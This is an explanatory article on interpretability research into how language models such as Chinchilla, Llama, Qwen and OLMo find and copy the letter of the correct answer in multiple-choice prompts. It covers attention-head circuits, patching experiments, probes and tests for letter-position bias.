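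They tested attention and copying separately. Changing the class of an earlier sentence while keeping its label changed the answer mainly through the keys at the label, which help determine where the readers attend. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed the answer mainly through the values, which determine what the readers copy. For the eight sharpest readers in Qwen, patching in the values from the swapped prompt moved the preference by 2.16 towards the other label, while patching in the keys moved it by 0.56 the opposite way. The preference is the difference in log-probability between the two labels, which equals the logit difference when each label is one token.

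Unlike GPT-2 small's name movers, the readers are numerous and individually weak. Qwen has about ninety. Removing the most important one lowered the preference for the right label by only 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The readers also differ in how directly they write the answer. In Qwen, only about a third of their effect reaches the logits directly, and the rest passes through later attention heads and MLPs. In Llama, blocking those later routes did not reduce the effect, so its readers fit the definition of a mover head more closely.

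Gao and Gao count a link in the circuit as recurring in another model if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and a matched control has no clear effect. The size of the effect can differ. By this standard, they conclude that the same algorithm recurs in all three models, though different heads carry it out. Two heads in Qwen account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, while in the other two models the effect is spread over many heads. Qwen also has 24 heads that write against the most recent label, much like negative movers. In Llama, such heads stand out only when the researchers remove them as a group.

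In this task too, the ability to copy a repeated label appeared first across OLMo-2's training checkpoints, and the readers' preference for labels of the right class appeared last. The 1-billion-parameter model never developed that preference or learned the task.

Some kinds of copying may develop much later than Pythia's name movers. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 training run and counted the heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The count stayed around 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. The timing could be specific to that run.

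An ablation alone can't establish that a newer model has a mover head. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 on IOI, removing one head at a time. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the most important head was in layer 0, and removing it lowered the logit difference by 175% and 90%, respectively. Venkatesh concludes that the circuit depends on a single head, and attributes this to Qwen's design, in which several heads share keys and values.

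A head in layer 0 is very unlikely to be a name mover. No earlier layer has marked which name is repeated, so a layer 0 head that copied names would, if anything, favour "John", which appears twice. More likely, later heads depend on what this head writes, much as GPT-2 small depends on its first MLP. The prompts may also have mattered, since Venkatesh measured a logit difference of 0.29 for the fully trained Pythia-160M, while Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79.

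## Finding the heads that pick the answer letter in Chinchilla

A name mover copies a word that is itself the answer, but in a multiple-choice question the model has to give a letter that stands for the answer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that produce this letter in Chinchilla in their paper *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

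Their questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt begins with a sentence about a highly knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions. The question follows, then four options on separate lines, labelled (A) to (D). The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so END is the opening bracket and the next token should be the letter of the right option. Without the bracket, Chinchilla would spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

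### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The model has to work out which option is right and then find that option's letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call the second ability symbol binding and find that many models lack it. GPT-3 chose "A" when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. With the order reversed, it still chose "A", which now meant French beans.

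They also gave several models 100 science questions with the four options in all 24 orders, and measured how often each model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option is listed first in a quarter of the orders. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to 25%, so the smaller GPT-2 models are unlikely to have a working circuit for this task.

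Lieberum and colleagues found a similar gap in the Chinchilla family. They gave three models five solved examples, then scored each model by the answer letter it ranked highest and, separately, by the option text it ranked highest. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

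The 7-billion-parameter model picks the right text somewhat more often than chance but picks the right letter barely more often than chance. This suggests it has some of the knowledge but can't convert it into a letter. The gap is only six points, though, and accuracy by text is an imperfect measure of knowledge. As Robinson and colleagues point out, a model may assign a low probability to a right answer just because its wording is unusual.

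A second test gives clearer evidence because it needs no factual knowledge. The prompt gives a string, such as "concent", and asks which of four options is the same string. Only the largest model did better than chance. The two smaller models had a loss of about 1.39 (ln 4), the same as a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to choose between them. Lieberum and colleagues think only the largest model has this ability because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn.

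### Narrowing 5,200 components to 45

Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads and one MLP, or 5,200 components in total. The researchers used questions from six MMLU topics on which the model does especially well, this time without solved examples. They looked only for the components that turn the answer into a letter and did not study how the model knows the facts.

They started with direct logit attribution. If $f$ is a component's output at END, its direct effect on the logit of letter $\ell$ and its net effect on the right letter $c$ are

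$$\Delta_\ell(f) = \frac{f\cdot W_U[\ell]}{\mathrm{RMS}}, \qquad \mathrm{net}(f) = \Delta_c(f) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Delta_\ell(f)$$

RMS is the root mean square of the final residual vector. Chinchilla divides by it where GPT-2 would divide by a standard deviation. A head that adds 3 to the right letter's logit and 1 to each of the others raises the average by 1.5, so its net effect is 1.5. A head that adds 3 to all four has a net effect of zero, even though it makes the model much more likely to answer with a letter. The measure leaves out such components for the same reason that the logit difference leaves out a head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally. The researchers found several of these components but did not study them.

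A few components had fairly large net effects, averaged over 128 prompts, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the sum of the positive effects. That sum excludes components that consistently push against the right letter, so 80% isn't the share of the model's final preference that these 45 explain.

Next they patched each of the 45 components separately. They ran the model on one question, replaced the component's output with its output from another question with a different answer, and measured the change in the logit of the second question's letter. These total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. Later components may weaken a preference that is too strong, or backup behaviour may interfere.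 Such compensation is plausible, since McGrath and colleagues found it in a smaller model of the same family. On questions with the answer B, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect, and the researchers did not know why. Because of these problems, they did not use the total effects to shorten the list.

Patching all 45 together had a much clearer effect. With their outputs from the second question inserted, the model mostly gave the second question's letter, and its accuracy and loss on that question returned most of the way to normal. These components are therefore nearly enough to carry the choice of letter to the output, but they may not be the ones that determine the letter. As Lieberum and colleagues note, this kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit. Any group of components that all the relevant information passes through would give the same result.

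The methods from GPT-2 small thus also worked on a much larger model, but the project took many months of manual work, according to Nanda's informal summary, also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*

### Four kinds of head

To sort the 32 heads, the researchers looked at where each one attends from END. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head that attends strongly to a position with a tiny value vector takes almost nothing from it. The heads fell roughly into four groups:

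| Type | Where it attends from END |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter heads | The label of the right option |
| Uniform heads | All four labels, about equally |
| Single-letter heads | Mostly one fixed label |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The boundaries are not sharp, and a few heads fit none of the groups well. The name "amplification heads" is a guess based on those heads' late layers and attention patterns. They may strengthen information already near the end of the prompt.

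Most single-letter heads attend in the same way whichever answer is right, so one alone can't solve the task. For example, a head that always attends to "B" reads from a label that comes before the text of option B, so the label can't contain information about whether that option is right. Only the label "D" could contain this information about its own option, by elimination, because the other three options come before it. Several single-letter heads might still solve the task together. Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised too. They strongly raise one or two letters when those are right, but barely help, or even hurt, when another letter is right.

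Correct-letter heads work for all four letters. L40 H62, head 62 in layer 40, has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. When the right option is C, for example, it attends from the final bracket to the "C" labeling that option and raises the logit of "C", so it meets the definition of a mover head.

### Why attention to the labels matters

One plausible mechanism resembles induction. While processing option B, the model could copy the letter "B" onto the text that follows. At END, a head would then attend to the text of the correct option and copy the letter stored there.

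The heads that write the letter in Chinchilla attend almost entirely to the labels, whereas under this mechanism they would attend to the option texts. Among the heads with large direct effects, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 take anything substantial from other parts of the prompt. A label also can't hold information about its own option's text, because the text comes later and information moves only forward. Lieberum and colleagues therefore ruled this mechanism out for Chinchilla, although *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in newer models that do something close to it.

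This leaves two ways for a head to find the right label. The query at END may already specify which option is right, so the head only has to look up its letter. Or the labels may hold enough information about the options before them. In the second case, a head could give a label no attention if the right option has already appeared, and otherwise give it more attention the more wrong options have come before. If C is right, "A" follows no wrong options, "B" follows one and "C" follows two, while "D" follows the right option and gets no attention. "C" would get the most attention even if the query held no information about the answer. The researchers suspect that head L30 H45 uses some version of this second method.

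### How L24 H18 directs the correct-letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find what shapes the correct-letter heads' queries. They took each earlier component's output at END from a second question, passed it only to the attention input of a correct-letter head, and measured how much attention moved to the second question's correct label. Six heads had the strongest effects.

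The researchers named three of them, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, content gatherers. These heads attend from END to the last tokens of the correct option's text. They sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty in the model. The other three, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, much as amplification heads do. They may clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers have written there, but the researchers did not test this.

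L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent influence. It had already stood out in the single-component patching because its direct effect on the letters was small but its total effect was very large. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern.

L24 H18 attends to the right option's text 16 layers before L40 H62 attends to its label. Some earlier part of the model must therefore have produced the information that distinguishes the right option from the others. The researchers suggest that the content gatherer's query holds a compressed version of the question, which the head matches with a summary at the end of each option. They did not test this, so the circuit analysis explains how Chinchilla finds the letter of the right option much better than how it determines which option is right.

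Because the route goes through L24 H18, part of the excluded mechanism may still be at work. To direct L40 H62 to the third label, the content gatherer has to pass on something that identifies the third option, such as its letter or its place in the list. The end of the option's text could hold this information because it comes after the label. Information about the label may therefore travel to the text, but later heads would use it to find the label instead of writing the letter from the text.

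The correct-letter heads also read the letter through their values. The researchers used the residual stream at different depths to calculate what each head would write if it attended fully to a label. The head's effect on that label's letter grew steadily from layer to layer. Nearly all of the growth came from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, and it was the same whether or not the label was correct. A copy score taken after the first MLP, as in GPT-2 small, would therefore probably understate how well these heads copy. Different heads also depended on different MLPs, so they don't all read the letter from the same directions in the residual stream.

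### Splitting the query and the key

The researchers then asked which part of the query and the key makes the right label stand out. For every correct-letter head, they collected the queries at END and the keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts. They wrote each query as the average query plus a deviation, $q = q_\mu + q_\delta$, and did the same for the keys, $k = k_\mu + k_\delta$. The attention score is then $(q_\mu + q_\delta)\cdot(k_\mu + k_\delta)$, which multiplies out into the sum of four terms:

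| Term | What it can do |
|---|---|
| $q_\mu\cdot k_\mu$ | Raise or lower all labels equally, by the same amount in every prompt |
| $q_\delta\cdot k_\mu$ | Raise or lower all labels equally, by an amount that depends on the prompt |
| $q_\mu\cdot k_\delta$ | Favour one label because of its key alone |
| $q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$ | Favour the label whose key matches this prompt's query |

The first two terms can't help the heads choose between the labels, but they can make all four stand out from the rest of the prompt. The researchers suspect that the average query does this, since the heads attend almost only to the labels.

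The third term would be large for the right label if the keys recorded which option was right and the query were always the same. In every correct-letter head, only the fourth term indicated which letter was right. This is evidence against choosing by elimination from the labels, at least in these heads. As with the name movers, the information that determines where to attend arrives through the query.

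### Three directions and a tetrahedron

Queries and keys in Chinchilla have 128 dimensions each. To find out how many of them matter, Lieberum and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the deviations $q_\delta$ and $k_\delta$ together and kept the three strongest directions. These accounted for about 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the head. For the values, which they did not centre, three directions accounted for 80% to 90%.

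The heads' direct effects barely changed when the researchers replaced the full queries, keys and values with the reduced ones. The researchers also calculated a head's attention from another question's reduced queries and keys and patched it in. This changed the model's answer as much as patching in attention calculated from the full queries and keys.

In the three-dimensional space for L40 H62, the keys form four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries form looser clusters that point in roughly the same directions, so when the answer is B, the query points towards the keys for "B". The researchers speculate that the keys stay nearly the same from prompt to prompt, while the spread in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

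The tetrahedron is less surprising than it looks, because subtracting the average key makes the four cluster centres add up to zero, and four such points always fit in three dimensions. The more informative results are that the clusters are tight and that the queries use the same three directions. The match between queries and keys is imperfect. When the researchers compared their averages, every correct-letter head had considerable overlap between at least two letters.

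A simplified, invented version shows how the geometry can select a label. Suppose the centred keys are

$$A=(1,1,1),\quad B=(1,-1,-1),\quad C=(-1,1,-1),\quad D=(-1,-1,1)$$

and the centred query for the answer B is also $(1,-1,-1)$. Its dot product with the key for B is 3, and with each of the other keys it is −1. If the head attends only to the labels and these numbers are the final scores, the softmax gives "B" a weight of $e^3/(e^3+3e^{-1})$, or 95%.

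### Is it the letter or the place in the list?

On ordinary questions, the option labelled B is always the second option, so the clusters could represent either the label or the position. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the clusters represent "nth item in a list", which would let the head work with any labels. To test this, they kept the three directions found with the labels A to D, changed the prompts, and repeated the attention patching. They left the values at full size because three directions fitted to the letters A to D were unlikely to represent other labels.

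| Change to the prompt | Result with the three directions |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks | Little difference |
| No opening sentence about the AI | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Clearly worse, but a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | No apparent contribution from the heads |

A feature that encodes only the identities of A, B, C and D should have been useless with random letters, while one that encodes only an item's position in the list should have worked as well as before. The result was between the two, so the three directions seem to encode both letter identity and position.

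The number test is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly on these prompts even without patching, and a head can hardly copy a right answer that the rest of the model hasn't found. The researchers also had to change the label format and the end of the prompt so that each number would be a separate token. In an informal check, the values at the numbers seemed intact but the heads gave them almost no attention, which suggests that the problem was in matching rather than copying.

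The query and key vectors help explain the losses. Keys from the altered prompts usually pointed in very similar directions to the original key clusters, and the queries mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those clusters. But both queries and keys were closer to their averages when the prompts used random letters, and closer still when they used numbers.

Shorter vectors matter because the softmax depends on the size of the scores. In the invented example, halving the query and the keys leaves their directions unchanged but divides every dot product by four, so the weight on "B" falls from 95% to 48%. At a quarter of the original lengths, the weight is only 30%, close to the 25% of an even split. A head can therefore represent "second item" in the right direction and still attend to the second label barely more than to the others.

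A third possibility is absolute position in the prompt, where a query could encode "attend to token 110", for example. This can't be the main signal, because the patched queries and keys came from prompts of different lengths, with their labels at different positions, and the reduced attention still worked.

Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed result. Part of the feature may depend on the letter itself, or the feature may represent position in a list but be weaker for unusual lists, since the model has probably seen many lists labelled A, B, C, D and few labelled X, P, B, G. The random-letter test can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict weaker performance with unfamiliar labels.

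A reply under Nanda's summary suggests that the mixture may be natural, since there is no reason for a model to rely on only one of "nth item", "labelled A" and "two wrong answers came before" if it can use all three at once. Another comment points out that training does little to make a model distinguish "second option" from "option B" if the second option is always labelled B.

"Nth item in a list" is therefore a partial explanation of L40 H62. It fits the usual labels, and it explains why the vectors for other labels keep roughly the same directions. But it doesn't predict how long those vectors will be, so it doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend. The researchers ran into this problem when describing the head as a short computer program, with the keys as item numbers, the query as the right item's number and the values as the letters. The program is easy to follow, but unlike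 the head, it would work equally well with any labels. It also can't predict what the head would do with mixed labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

The evidence comes mainly from six topics in one format. The researchers report finding largely the same components when the model had to match a given string, which suggests that the circuit doesn't depend on factual questions.

### Compared with a name mover

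| | Name movers in GPT-2 small | Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Attend from END to | The indirect object's name | The label of the right option |
| Main influence on the query | S-inhibition heads, which signal what to avoid | Content gatherers, above all L24 H18, which signal what to find |
| What the query specifies | Mostly a place in the sentence, partly a name | Partly a place in the list, partly a letter |
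| What they copy | The name they attend to | The letter they attend to |

The clearest difference is in the second row. With two names, the model can single out the right one by signalling the wrong one, but with four options it would have to signal three wrong ones. Like L24 H18, the content gatherers in GPT-2 medium's coloured-objects task signal what to find, but they attend to the question, whereas L24 H18 attends to the text of the answer.

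In both circuits, a token's position matters as well as the token itself. In GPT-2 small, position had more than twice the effect of the name. The Chinchilla experiments removed the familiar letters without putting letter and position in conflict, so they don't give a comparable ratio.

The evidence for copying is also narrower in Chinchilla. Wang and colleagues tested name movers on many names, but Lieberum and colleagues measured the correct-letter heads' values mainly on four letters. They raise the possibility that these heads can't promote other labels. The random-letter test suggests that they can, because changing only the heads' attention made the new correct letters more probable. However, later components could have caused some of that increase.

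## Testing how newer models choose an answer letter

Chinchilla's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check its correct-letter heads directly, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues did this in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), using Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

### A task that needs no knowledge

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task called Colors, which gives the answer in the prompt so that it tests only whether a model can find the right letter. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. Each prompt starts with three solved examples, and there are 105 test questions. Every model answered perfectly when it only had to name the colour, so errors on the lettered version come from matching the colour to its letter.

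Each Colors question has 12 versions, which combine four positions for the right colour with three sets of labels (A B C D, Q Z R X, and 1 2 3 4). The researchers also used MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on Colors but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those two benchmarks are mostly due to the difficulty of the questions.

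Between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, the base version of Olmo went from near chance to near 100% on Colors, while it still did poorly on the harder benchmarks.

### Where the choice reaches the end of the prompt

To find where a model chooses the letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on two versions of a question, one with the answer A and one with the answer B. They then picked one layer at a time and replaced the whole residual stream at END after that layer with its value from the other version. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 24 generally left the answer unchanged, and patching at layer 24 switched it. Patching later layers also switched it, because the stream carries the choice forward. When they patched single heads, one head in layer 24 accounted for the effect there.

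They also multiplied the stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped at that point. The correct letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29, after the choice had arrived. The researchers suggest that the model takes a few layers to turn the choice into a letter. The head in layer 24 therefore seems closer to a content gatherer than to a correct-letter head.

Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 produced most of the preference for one letter over the others. The MLPs mainly raised the scores of all four letters together, unlike the specialised MLPs in Chinchilla. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads wrote noticeably towards any letter, and some of these favoured particular letters.

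These experiments measure what the heads write but not where they attend. A head that writes the right letter is a correct-letter head only if it copied the letter from the label. It could instead have read the letter at the end of the option or strengthened something already at END.

### Unusual labels

With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen first favoured A, B, C or D, even though those letters weren't labels in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28. The labels O, E, B and P gave a similar result, but when the labels were numbers, the letters A to D never gained much probability.

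Patching showed the same delay. When the two prompts had the right answer in different positions, Olmo's answer switched at layer 24. When the other prompt had unusual labels, its label took over only from layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered when the researchers changed letters to numbers and kept the right answer in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may represent the position of the right option, and layer 29 the label at that position.

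*MIB* tests this idea with prompts for which place and letter predict different answers. Suppose the right answer is the third option in a prompt whose options are labelled A to D, and the second option in a prompt whose options are labelled Q, Z, R, X. An experimenter copies part of the second prompt's residual stream into the first prompt's. The model should then answer "B", the second label in the first prompt, if that part represents the place, or "Z" if it represents the label.

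Using directions trained to represent the right option's place, the best layer gave the predicted answer 93% of the time in Gemma-2 2B, 91% in Llama 3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Copying the whole vector, which needs no training, gave it 77%, 68% and 99% of the time, respectively. These averages overstate how well the test separates the two accounts, because they include pairs of prompts with the same labels, for which both accounts predict the same answer. The results still support the idea that the model has a step where it represents the right option's place separately from its letter, much like the "nth item" feature proposed for Chinchilla.

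### Choosing an option before its letter

Patching only at END can miss a choice the model made earlier in the prompt, so Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined the ends of the options. They tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 2,365 school science questions and a version of Colors that states the colour ("This object is white"), so that the models can't rely on remembered colours. The prompts end with "Answer: (".

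They trained linear probes, classifiers that use a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to predict which of the four options was the winner. The probes became accurate in the middle layers at the newline after the last option, but their accuracy at the tokens of "Answer: (" stayed low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

To find out whether these probes detected a place or a letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the option texts where they were, and tested the same probes again:

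| What the probe has to identify | At the newline after the last option | Near the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The right option's place | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails in the late layers |
| The right option's new letter | Fails in every layer | Nearly perfect in the late layers |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and later attach its letter. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they also patched the directions the probes had found. A score of 0 meant that a patch had no effect on the original answer's logit, and 1 meant full recovery. The effect was negligible at the newline after the last option, rose sharply only near the end of the prompt, and exceeded 1 at the final bracket. The early record of the chosen option therefore doesn't seem to control the answer by itself, at least along those directions.

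The newline after each option gave stronger evidence of an early choice. A second probe predicted from this position whether its option was the right one. The researchers swapped either the labels or the texts of two options, then copied newline values from the original prompt into the changed one. They matched the options either by text or by label:

| What they copied | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
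|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, same label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole vector, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, same label | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that the probe direction is tied to the label. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as right. Matching by text then copies a high value onto an option that already has one, so little should change. Matching by label gives the high value to a wrong option, and the model moves towards that option's letter. Under either explanation, the direction influences the answer, more strongly in Llama than in Qwen.

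In the third row, only the labels differ between the prompts. Copying the newline vectors of the same texts restores the original letter, so these vectors must also hold information about the label before the text. The study examines the whole residual stream and leaves attention heads to later research, so it doesn't show whether a few correct-letter heads attach the letter or many components do so together.

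### Heads that read the end of an option

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) studied 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found heads, which they call select-and-copy heads, that attend from END to the newline after the right option. In some models the label served almost the same purpose, but not consistently.

They scored each option by the dot product of a head's query at END with its key at the option's newline, without the rotation that these models use to encode position. On HellaSwag, the best head in Llama 3.1 8B picked the right option 64.0% of the time, while the model gave the right letter only 39.2% of the time. So the model often had information about the right option but still gave the wrong letter. However, because the score leaves out position, the head may not attend most to the highest-scoring option.

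The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found also read the ends of the answer options. The researchers tested head L17 H24 on questions where a persuasive passage had changed Llama-3 8B's answer. Restoring only the head's attention pattern raised the correct letter's probability by 42 percentage points. Restoring its whole output raised it by 47 points, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended.

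The decision heads select an option differently from the heads in Chinchilla, where the query had to match the right label's key. A single feature of their keys largely determines which option gets the most attention, while the query mainly affects how concentrated the attention is. This fits Wong and colleagues' evidence that the end of each option holds a signal of whether that option is right.

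The Chinchilla account therefore holds only in part for newer models. They also use a small number of heads and seem to represent the right option's position before they represent its letter. But several of them have heads that copy the option's identity from the end of its text, which Lieberum and colleagues ruled out for the heads that write the letter in Chinchilla.

### How a preference for "A" can pass for a correct-letter head

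Suppose a model is asked "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with the options (A) yellow, (B) grey, (C) blue and (D) pink. One of its heads always gives 0.85 of its attention to the label "A" and 0.05 to each other label, and raises each letter's logit by four times the attention it gives that letter. "A" gains 3.4 and the other letters gain 0.2 each. Lieberum and colleagues' net effect, the right letter's gain minus the average gain across all four, is 3.4 − 1.0 = 2.4. The head attends to the right label, copies it and has a positive net effect, so it passes every test on this prompt.

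If "yellow" moves to another place, the head still favours "A", and its net effect on the right letter is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The net effect averages (2.4 − 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0 over all four places. But if "A" is right in 40% of the test questions, the average over the whole test is 0.4 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the head appears to help.

Changing the prompt in different ways separates three kinds of head:

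| Options in order | Correct-letter head attends to | Head that prefers "A" | Head that prefers the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) yellow (B) grey (C) blue (D) pink | A | A | A |
| (A) pink (B) yellow (C) grey (D) blue | B | A | A |
| (C) pink (A) grey (B) yellow (D) blue | B | A | C |
| (Q) grey (Z) blue (R) yellow (X) pink | R | No clear choice | Q |

### Permuting the options and changing the labels

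The first check is to put the correct option in each of the four positions equally often. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test for this design. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the options' content, its accuracies for the four positions must add up to 1, because each accuracy is the rate at which the model chooses that position. The same test works for the label a head attends to most. A head that always attends most to "A" scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1, while one that always attends most to the correct label scores 4.

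For the model's answers, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often the chosen option changes from how strongly the changing answers favour certain letters. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options. A model that answers "A" every time has chosen four different options, so the question counts as a flip. If $f$ is the share of all answers that fall on each letter, and $g$ is the same for flipped questions only, then

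$$\operatorname{std}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \operatorname{std}(g)$$

because a question with a stable choice contributes equally to every letter. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions and gives "A" for 55% of those answers, with the rest spread evenly. Another flips on 80% and gives "A" for 40%. Both have an overall spread of 0.069, although their behaviour is quite different.

Across 41 models, correcting for a model's preference for certain letters mainly reduced the second factor and barely changed the flip rate. Ablating a head that just prefers "A" should probably have the same effect, while ablating a correct-letter head should also make the model worse at following the right option.

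Rotation alone can't separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its position, because "A" always comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered "D" on 22 of 50 questions, and "D" was always the last option. Shuffling or replacing the labels separates the two effects, as in the last two rows of the table of heads.

A head's score also depends on which label the test counts as a success. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. For every set of labels tested, these heads were among the ten with the largest attention margins. The margin compares the most attended label with the others, whether or not that label is correct, so a head that always attends to the first label could also score well.

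### Sorting the errors and testing heads together

When the model gets the letter wrong, an experimenter can then check whether it gives the right answer in words. If it does, the error is probably in matching the answer to its letter. A head that passes on the model's choice should also attend to the wrong option when the model chooses it. If the head attends to the right option but the model gives another letter, later components may be overriding the head.

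Whether an answer flips when the options are reordered isn't enough to classify a model's errors. Ok and colleagues found that flips were more common when the two leading options had similar probabilities, so a flip can reflect uncertainty about the answer. A stable answer can also be wrong. When they combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

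The heads also need to be tested together, because ablating one may have little effect if others compensate. When Tulchinskii and colleagues set all the select-and-copy heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, accuracy fell to near chance. This shows that the group matters, but zero ablation can also disrupt other processing.

A more specific test is to patch the whole group, replacing its outputs with those from a prompt that has a different right answer, and see whether the model switches to that answer's letter. A head that always writes "A" has the same output in both prompts, so patching it can't contribute to the switch.
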